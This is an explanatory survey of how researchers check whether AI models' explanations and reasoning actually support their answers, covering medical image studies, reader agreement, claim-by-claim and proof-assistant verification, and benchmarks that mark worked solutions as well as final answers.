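A model that gives the right diagnosis but describes the image wrongly could mislead a doctor who relies on the description. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*. They tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz for medical professionals.

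The prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image, give the relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine doctors, each from a different specialty, first answered the questions in their own field. They then marked each section of GPT-4V's responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official answer and explanation available.

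GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The doctors scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 60 of GPT-4V's 169 right answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The other 109 had no flaws, which gives a joint accuracy of 53% across all questions.

Most of the flaws were in reading the image. Among the right answers, 27.2% came with a flawed description of the image, 12.4% with flawed reasoning and 8.9% with flawed medical knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it picked the right eye condition without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar one.

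These flaws vary in seriousness. Under the marking guidelines, a description that missed minor details was "partially correct" even if the omission didn't affect the overall interpretation. The 35.5% probably includes such cases, so it doesn't mean that a third of the diagnoses lacked support. The doctors also didn't write explanations of their own to be marked, so the study has no comparable figure for them.

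### Medical studies since 2024

GPT-4V is now an old model, and later studies suggest that explanations of medical images have improved considerably. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on Japan's examination for specialist radiologists. Two radiologists rated responses from four of the models to 92 questions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had written which.

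| | Answer accuracy with images (%) | Without images (%) | Median rating, first radiologist | Median rating, second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 57 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 72 | 67 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 59 | 4 | 5 |

(The accuracy figures cover 233 questions from three years of the examination.)

The ratings rose from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the same generation as GPT-4V, to the 2025 models. But the radiologists rated whole responses, including ones with wrong answers, so a model's rating rises when it gets more answers right. The medians therefore can't show whether right answers now come with better reasons.

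o3 answered 67% of the questions correctly without images, and adding them made no statistically significant difference. Gemini's accuracy rose 11 points with images. Although o3 was slightly more accurate, one of the two radiologists rated Gemini's explanations significantly higher. We would expect this if o3 more often worked out the answer from the wording of the question and Gemini more often from the image, but the study didn't test that directly.

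Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 198 radiology questions with images, some of them from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Two radiologists, working together, read each model's reasoning and judged, yes or no, whether it identified the type of scan, the part of the body, the abnormality and the abnormality's location.

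All five models identified the type of scan and the part of the body at least 99% of the time. The other results varied more, in percent:

| | Answer accuracy | Abnormality identified | Location right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Doubao | 74.7 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 89.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.2 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Yuanbao | 63.6 | 68.2 | 84.8 |

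Liu and colleagues report answers and reasons separately, but their scores for Gemini 3 Pro imply that at most 19% of its right answers had a flawed description, which is below GPT-4V's 27.2%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 170 of the 198 questions correctly. Across all 198, it missed the abnormality on 23 and got the location wrong on 9, and it made no mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body. The share would reach 19% only if all 32 mistakes fell on different questions that it answered correctly.

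This points to real progress, but the two studies used mostly different questions and different standards. GPT-4V had to identify all the important features of an image to get full marks, while the 2026 models had to pass four specific checks. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives an upper limit of 46%, too high to show whether it improved on GPT-4V. A table of the four outcomes for each model would settle this.

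The 2026 results also differ from those of *DrVD-Bench* (2025), which asked separate questions about diagnoses and the visible signs behind them. *DrVD-Bench* found that many models were better at naming a disease than at recognising the lesion that supports the diagnosis, whereas all five models in the 2026 study identified the abnormality more often than they chose the right answer. The two tests may not measure quite the same ability, because *DrVD-Bench* marks answers to set questions, while the radiologists in the 2026 study read free text in which a model could mention or omit findings.

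A correct description is also weaker evidence if a model can produce it without seeing the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) examined the explanations that four models gave for Italian clinical questions. When the researchers replaced a heart trace with a blank picture, several models still confidently described abnormalities in it. When the researchers paired the same question with different images, models sometimes kept the same answer and supported it with contradictory descriptions.

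The researchers concluded that the models seemed to choose an answer first and then invent visual evidence for it. A reader who compares an explanation with the real image will catch a finding that isn't there. But if a model guesses the diagnosis from the question and then lists the usual signs of that disease, many of those signs will be in the image, and the reader will mark the reason as correct.

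### How well readers agree with one another

Readers often disagree about whether a reason is good. Most studies report this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two markers, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the ConceptARC study, four people independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of those rules. Because most rules fell into one class, they would have agreed on about half by chance. This gives a mean kappa of 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

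| Study | What readers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Class of a written rule | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Jin and colleagues | Description of the image | not given | 0.47 |
| Jin and colleagues | Medical knowledge | not given | 0.56 |
| Jin and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | not given | 0.70 |
| Hirano and colleagues | Overall quality from 1 to 5 | not given | 0.86 (weighted) |
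| Liu and colleagues | Four yes-or-no questions | 97.5–99.5% | 0.95–0.99 (adjusted) |

The last two rows use different versions of kappa, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The weighted version gives partial credit when two ratings are close, and the adjusted version corrects for nearly all the answers being "yes". Still, narrow questions seem to produce more agreement. Two radiologists can easily agree on whether a response mentions a fracture, but may disagree on whether it "demonstrates a thorough understanding" of an X-ray, which is part of the standard that Jin and colleagues used.

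*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning in six languages, found the same difference. The researchers removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked people which option the remaining text supported. Pairs of readers agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. They agreed less on whether the reasoning was coherent, with a kappa of 0.39. People made 72 of these annotations and a model judged the other 66,000 or so examples, so the study's comparisons between languages depend on the model's judgments.

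Disagreement matters most when few of the reasons are really bad. If readers wrongly reject 5% of good reasons and miss 20% of bad ones, they will report about 9% as bad when the true share is 5%, and about 24% when it is 25%. Such errors make careful solvers look worse and narrow the gap between them and careless ones. The true difference between people and o3 on the grid puzzles could therefore be somewhat larger than the reported one.

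Agreement was lowest on GPT-4V's image descriptions, the section where the doctors found the most flaws. Jin and colleagues measured agreement on only 34 questions, all in internal medicine, and a single doctor marked each response in the main study. Across the nine specialties, doctors who answered more questions correctly themselves also found more flaws in GPT-4V's reasons (rank correlation 0.92). If that is because weaker doctors missed some flaws, the 35.5% figure is too low. But there were only nine doctors, each marking different questions, so GPT-4V may instead have given worse reasons in some specialties than in others.

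Well-written rationales can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's radiology trade article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of people who worked with suggestions from a language model. Better rationales multiplied the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion by 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 20% of wrong suggestions, better rationales would raise that to about 30%. Expertise lowered those odds by nearly half. The doctors who marked GPT-4V had some protection because they could consult the official explanation, but a doctor with a new patient has no such reference.

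## Breaking an explanation into claims that can be checked

Readers agree more often on narrow questions than on the overall quality of an explanation. Evaluators can narrow the questions by splitting an explanation into separate claims and marking each one.

WorldTree, a collection of school science questions with written explanations, asks which trait of bean plants does not depend on changes in the environment: leaf colour, seed type, bean production or plant height. The correct answer is seed type. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined the explanation that comes with it, which makes six claims:

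1. A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. Plants are organisms.
5. Bean plants are plants.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Most readers would probably accept this explanation, but a careful marker could object to several parts of it. If the whole explanation gets a single mark, two markers could both write "wrong" for unrelated reasons, and nobody could tell from the mark what to correct.

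### Truth, relevance, support and gaps

A marker can first check whether each claim is true. Plants do inherit their seed type, but the contrast between inherited and acquired characteristics is a simplification, because a plant can inherit tallness and still end up short in poor soil.

The marker can then ask whether each claim is relevant. The claims that plants are organisms and that bean plants are plants mainly connect the question's wording to that of the other claims. A claim that beans contain protein would be true but irrelevant.

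For a conclusion, the marker asks whether the earlier claims support it. Here the conclusion is that changes in the environment do not affect seed type. It doesn't quite follow, because an environment that affects acquired characteristics might affect inherited ones too. The explanation therefore leaves out a claim it needs, that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics.

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be useless. "Changes in the environment do not affect seed type" is true and relevant, and the answer follows from it, but it only repeats the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,221 crowd-written reasons from CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and found that 88% added no background knowledge. For example, one question was where a person can find clothes that aren't pants, and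 the reason given for "dress shop" just restated the question with the answer filled in. Markers therefore also need to check whether an explanation adds anything.

### REVEAL's labels for each step

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, put similar questions to annotators about 1,002 reasoning chains, the step-by-step text that models write before a final answer. Their dataset, REVEAL, has 3,360 steps written by three language models. Five annotators labelled each step as follows:

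1. They decided whether the step was relevant to the question.
2. They decided whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both.
3. They compared each fact with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked it as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. They judged whether each inference followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that the stated facts were true.

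In one example, a model gives Texas's population as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is false, but the inference from the two figures is correct. Marking the figure and the inference separately shows that the model needs a better source for its facts.

Nearly all the steps (98.6%) were relevant, and 1,063 of the 1,250 inferences were correct. But the Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the facts, and only 200 chains were correct at every step.

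That 20% is probably too low. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were false. For 13 others, the paragraphs were relevant, but the annotator would have needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's top league. For six, the search returned irrelevant paragraphs. The 1,002 chains also exclude the 18% of the original collection on which annotators disagreed most.

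### How small error rates add up

If every claim has to pass, a marker's mistakes accumulate. Suppose an explanation makes ten sound claims and a marker passes each one 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole explanation passes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.

| Number of sound claims | Whole passes, at 95% per claim | Whole passes, at 99% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
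| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Mistakes may not be independent. If they are concentrated in a few confusing explanations, as many as 95% of the ten-claim explanations could pass. If no explanation contains more than one mistake, only 50% would pass.

Requiring every claim to pass puts longer explanations at a disadvantage, even when the extra claims are correct. The result also depends on how finely someone splits the text. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, the bean plant explanation passes 74% of the time as six claims, but 86% of the time if an editor merges them into three.

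Current AI models used as judges are less reliable than the marker in this example. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition mathematics with human labels on each step. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the wrong steps, and its other scores imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, it would accept every step of a correct ten-step solution about a third of the time.

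Combining judges helped find errors but also rejected more sound steps. After discussion, a panel of five open-weight models caught 77.4% of the wrong steps but accepted only about 85% of the sound ones.

### Fatal, major and minor errors

Rating errors by severity keeps a trivial slip from failing a whole explanation. If only fatal errors count, a sound explanation fails only when the marker reports a fatal error that isn't there. If that happens for 1% of sound claims, an explanation with ten sound claims passes about 90% of the time.

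The difficulty is deciding what counts as fatal. Wang and colleagues gave their judges these definitions:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Teaches a false general rule or fact | A wrong formula |
| Major | Weakens the reasoning in one place | An arithmetic mistake |
| Minor | Doesn't affect the outcome | A rounding difference |
| Neutral | Not an error | A different approach |

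These definitions suit the aim of selecting text to train other models, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a reason supports an answer, because an arithmetic mistake that ruins the conclusion may be only "major", while a wrong formula in a side remark may be "fatal". The missing "only" in the bean plant explanation is hard to place on any such scale, since a science teacher might call it minor, but a logician would say the argument fails without it.

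The share of right answers with wrong reasons can depend greatly on how severe an error must be to count. In one study, a panel of judges checked 1,920 solutions that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for competition problems. Of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, the panel found an error of at least minor severity in 505, or 33%. It found an average of 0.17 fatal errors per solution with a right answer, so at most 17% of these solutions had one.

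Solutions with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal errors, about 14 times as many as solutions with correct answers, so the severity labels are informative. But the researchers didn't check these labels against human ones. They also told the judges to give any step that builds on an error the same severity as that error, so one early fatal error can lead to a long run of steps labeled fatal.

### Comparing an explanation with a reference

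The oldest automatic method compares the wording of the whole explanation with a reference reason, without testing whether any claim is true. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words in context, so it can give some credit for a paraphrase.

*e-ViL* compared such scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations that four models gave for correct answers about images. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and the human ratings put the explanations in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

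| Score | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The scores matched human ratings best on VQA-X, which has simple questions about photographs, and worst on VCR, which uses film stills. On VCR, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings. VCR's explanations are more speculative, so more good explanations share few words with the reference. Human ratings also vary, so even an ideal score would not correlate perfectly with them, but that can't explain a correlation near zero.

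The reference reason may also be poor. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) asked people whether each reference reason supported its answer. The judgments were favourable 87% of the time for VCR but only 67% for VQA-E, whose reasons came automatically from image captions. A model that matched the VQA-E references perfectly would often give a bad reason.

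For its main results, *e-ViL* therefore uses human ratings and multiplies them by answer accuracy. These are the results for three of the models on VQA-X:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Average explanation mark | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |

RVT explained its right answers slightly better than PJ-X but had fewer of them, so it has a lower product.

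The human raters also noted what was wrong with each explanation. Across the three datasets, e-UG described the image wrongly in 15.9% of its explanations, compared with 20.4% to 25.0% for the other models. But 25.0% of e-UG's explanations didn't justify the answer well enough, about the same as for the other models. e-UG used more information from the image than RVT did, which seems to have made its explanations more accurate but no better at justifying the answer.

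### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It can compare a claim with a source, or a conclusion with the claims before it, and the explanation doesn't have to use the same words as a reference.

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could judge if a Wikipedia paragraph supported a fact, and if a step followed from earlier steps. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages a model's F1 on sound steps and its F1 on faulty ones. The model scored 88.4 on the first task, better than several much larger general-purpose models, but only 47.3 on the second. About 80% of the inferences were correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would have scored about 44 on the second task.

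The researchers attribute this to its training on simple factual claims. A model can compare a sentence with a paragraph mostly by finding the same information in both, but to judge the bean plant conclusion, it has to combine several claims and notice that one of them works in the wrong direction.

### Checking claims against sources and images

Claim-by-claim checking uses a separate test for each kind of claim. On REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues asked four language models for a single verdict on each chain, and then combined the same models' verdicts on individual steps:

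| Model | One verdict on the chain | Verdicts on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |

Every model did better when it checked each step separately. When giving a single verdict, three of the four scored below 44, the score for rejecting every chain. Some of the improvement may come from the fact that 80% of the chains in REVEAL deserve rejection. Checking more steps gives a model more chances to reject a chain, which helps on this set but would hurt on a set of mostly sound chains.

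Splitting can also remove information needed to check a claim. One step in REVEAL mentions "Brown", meaning the basketball player Jaylen Brown. Outside its reasoning chain, the sentence could be about anyone named Brown. Jacovi and colleagues used a program to replace such references with full names, but it missed this one, and the search for evidence failed.

Checking claims about images takes more than one source. In an example from *e-ViL*, the question is what would happen if someone gave a man in a film still a bottle of wine. The reference explanation is that he is sad, sad people tend to drink too much, and drinking too much makes people drunk. A checker can look for sadness in the picture, but it needs another source for how sad people tend to behave, because an object detector can't check a general claim like that.

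The REVEAL tests used language models that are now several years old, but newer models still have difficulty checking long solutions. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on Hard2Verify but only 61.8 on DeltaBench, a 2025 set of long solutions in science, coding and general reasoning. A model would score 100 if it found every wrong step and accepted every correct one.

### Translating an explanation into logic

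A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given statements under fixed rules of logic. This check involves no guesswork, but someone first has to translate the explanation into the program's formal language.

Valentino and colleagues translated the bean plant explanation by hand. In simplified form, with *w* standing for any trait, its main claims are:

- Inherited(seed type)
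- Inherited(*w*) → not Acquired(*w*)
- Acquired(*w*) → Affected(*w*)

It follows that seed type is not acquired. But the rule about the environment covers only acquired traits, so we can't conclude whether the environment affects seed type. Reversing the last arrow, to Affected(*w*) → Acquired(*w*), adds the missing "only" and gives the intended conclusion. The full translation also exposed a smaller gap: the question is about *changes* in the environment, while the explanation is about the environment itself, so the argument needs another premise connecting the two.

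The researchers thought it reasonable to read "only" into the text, so they classified the explanation as missing a plausible premise. They applied the same method to samples from three collections of human-written explanations and found that most of the explanations were logically invalid, even though they seemed coherent. Strict validity is therefore a harsh standard for models, since people also leave out what they expect readers to know.

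Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated the process with the proof assistant Isabelle. In one of their examples, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. The system works as follows:

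1. A language model translates all three into logic. The explanation becomes ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)), meaning that anything that is a violin is also an instrument.
2. Isabelle reports errors in the notation, and the language model corrects them.
3. The language model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks it.
4. If the proof fails, the language model rewrites the explanation and the process starts again, up to ten times.

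*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improved the translation and the feedback. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed before and after rewriting, for the best language model in each study.

| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | GPT-4, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 36 → 84 | 41 → 95 |
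| QASC | usually 2 | 12 → 55 | 17 → 90 |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 2 → 37 | 7 → 73 |

Errors in the notation often stopped Isabelle from finding a proof, so the low initial figures don't mean that nearly all the explanations were bad. Collections with longer explanations did worse, as we would expect if each extra sentence adds a chance of error. The final figures are for rewritten explanations, so they measure how well the system repairs reasons, not how good the original reasons were.

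A proof also doesn't show that the explanation is true. If the language model adds the rule that all animals are mammals, Isabelle will use it. Contradictory rules are worse, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The 2025 system checks for contradictions by having Isabelle try to prove "False" from the explanation. If Isabelle succeeds, the rules contradict one another and the language model has to correct them.

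### Checking the translation

A proof can also succeed when the translation is wrong. Quan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing the step in which a language model checks words such as "all" and "some". The proportion of explanations that passed with DeepSeek-V3 barely changed, at 96%, 93% and 70% on the three datasets. But in a sample of translations they checked by hand, errors with these words rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, to 16%, 35% and 38%. The sample included translations from failed attempts, so these are not the error rates among explanations that passed.

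They also turned the logic back into sentences and measured how similar these were to the originals. This can expose invented content, but it again raises the problem of comparing wording. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that no procedure can determine whether one ordinary-language text supports another, so researchers have to estimate it.

Mathematics has the same problem even though its language is more precise. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation into Lean, a widely used proof language, might omit the condition that the set is not empty. That version is false, so a proof attempt should fail. Another translation might replace "there is a point at least as high as every other" with "for every point, there is one at least as high". This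 version is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself, so a proof would hide the mistake.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes when translating mathematical statements. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a single judge accepted 83% of the statements, and a further review classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. Most of the rest were the judge's mistakes.

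Even a perfect translation of the statement doesn't guarantee that the formal proof follows the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so a marker who relied on Lean would have accepted the faulty written argument.

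Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't check every argument in the paper.

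They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. This doesn't rule out checking a particular short explanation.

One way to do so is to split the translation as well. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), on proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, divides a written proof into segments so that the formal version can follow the same argument and fill in omitted steps without changing the structure. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, go further by matching individual phrases with parts of the formal statement and labeling each match, under stated assumptions about what the original means. In the bean plant example, a reviewer could then see where the translation had added "only" and decide whether the original explanation should get credit for it.

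## Marking the worked solution as well as the final answer

Many tests in mathematics and science ask only for a number or a formula, which a model can sometimes guess. Test-makers can guard against this by marking the working too.

### Guessing a short answer

Developers often test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. But researchers often let a model try a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. A model that can rule out most of the numbers before guessing will do better.

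*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2024 AIME. The problem asks for the largest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the curve x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The correct answer is 480. The model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. The only such square has BD² = 960, but the model also put the square's corner in the wrong place, which halved the result to the correct answer.

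Wen and colleagues point out that guessing is less of a problem in programming tests because the code has to run and produce the right output.

### IneqMath and its four step judges

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) marked both the answer and the working on IneqMath, a test of 200 new inequality problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. In about half the problems, the model must find the largest or smallest constant for which an inequality always holds. In the rest, it chooses which relation, such as "≥" or "<", holds between two expressions.

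A simple problem of the first type would ask for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't be more than 2, and 2 is the right answer. But this trial doesn't show that the inequality holds with C = 2 for every other a and b. A solver can prove that by showing that a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative.

One AI judge checks the final answer, and four others each look for one kind of fault in the working:

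- a general conclusion that rests only on particular cases, such as a = b = 1
- a logical gap, such as a missing step or an unsupported claim
- an approximation where the argument needs an exact value, such as 1.414 for √2
- an arithmetic mistake

A solution counts only if it passes all five judges. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Wrong-reason share |
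|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 92 |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 92 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 76 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.0 | 14 |

Grok 3 mini gave the most correct answers, but more than 90% of them came with faulty working. The paper's abstract gives the impression that even the best models scored below 10% when both the answer and the working had to be correct, but o4-mini and o3 scored higher.

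The answer accuracies of o3 and Gemini are probably too low, because the researchers limited solutions to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words). With a higher limit, o3's joint accuracy levelled off at around 31%. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, Gemini scored 43%, and 48% after criticising and revising its own work. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens left o1's score at 8.0%.

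Logical gaps were the most common fault. Averaged over all the models, 85.0% of solutions had one, and 59.7% drew a general conclusion from particular cases. Only 6.8% had arithmetic mistakes. The results therefore depend heavily on how much explanation the gap judge requires. Strict marking was reasonable because the prompt required "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps", but a teacher might accept some of the solutions that failed here for omissions.

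The researchers compared the judges with human markers on 80 solutions. The five judges had an average F1 of 0.93, although the arithmetic judge agreed with the human markers only 71% of the time. A single judge that looked for every fault at once agreed poorly with them.

### Expert marking of proofs

Another option is to ask for a full proof and have mathematicians mark it. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports expert marks for several leading models from early 2025 on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%, even though the leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer.

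Models then improved quickly. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, where contestants have to write complete proofs. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). An investor who gave the problems to four other leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that each scored 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

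Research problems are harder. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six out of ten on First Proof, a set of unpublished research-level problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the score at "six or seven" because some proofs were borderline. The expert markers passed a proof if they would accept it with minor revisions, so a proof with a small gap that would fail on IneqMath could pass here. The score is not a limit on what AI can prove, as OpenAI's theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations shows.

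Some collections use both kinds of marking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page describes a set of recent competition problems for which markers check the final answer, if there is one, and judges grade written proofs criterion by criterion.

A model that can write a perfect proof won't necessarily write one when a question asks only for a number. A guess can earn full marks on an answer-only test but earns little or nothing on a proof problem.

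### CoT-Pass@k

Wen and colleagues marked the working as well as the final answer because of a dispute about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards the ones whose final answer matches the answer key. In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that this training only makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already find.

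Their evidence was a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions has the right answer. Trained models did better than the original "base" models with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had many attempts. The formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of solutions the model wrote, c is the number with the right answer, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen solutions have the wrong answer.

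Suppose a model writes four solutions and two have the right answer. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and only one of these pairs has no right answer. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' right answers were lucky. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a solution only if the answer is right and a judge approves the chain of thought (CoT). If the judge approves only one of the two right solutions in the example, three of the six pairs contain no approved solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.50. For a single attempt, pass@1 equals answer accuracy and CoT-Pass@1 equals joint accuracy.

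Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller, specialised mathematics model judged each solution three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on CoT-Pass@k it stayed clearly behind for every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues conclude that rewarding right answers can extend what a model can reason through, as well as making it faster.

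The evidence for this in mathematics is fairly narrow. The two models differed little on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems. A second pair of models, in which the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, showed no clear gap on the AIME problems at large k, even with the new measure. The main result therefore comes from one pair of models on 60 problems.

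The judge's mistakes also matter more as k grows. Suppose a base model never reasons correctly on a problem but reaches the right answer in 20 of 1,024 solutions, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of bad reasoning. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of the 20, which is enough for full credit when k is 1,024. Requiring the judge to approve a solution all three times reduces this risk, but it may make the same mistake each time.

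That kind of error would make the base model look better and hide part of the gap. The gap would be misleading if the judge were more lenient towards the trained model's writing style. Wen and colleagues mention the related possibility that training produced solutions whose errors this judge can't identify. They checked many verdicts by hand and published the judge's results.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

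Wen and colleagues also explain how training could improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. They assume that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The training method makes a solution more likely if its reward is above its group's average.

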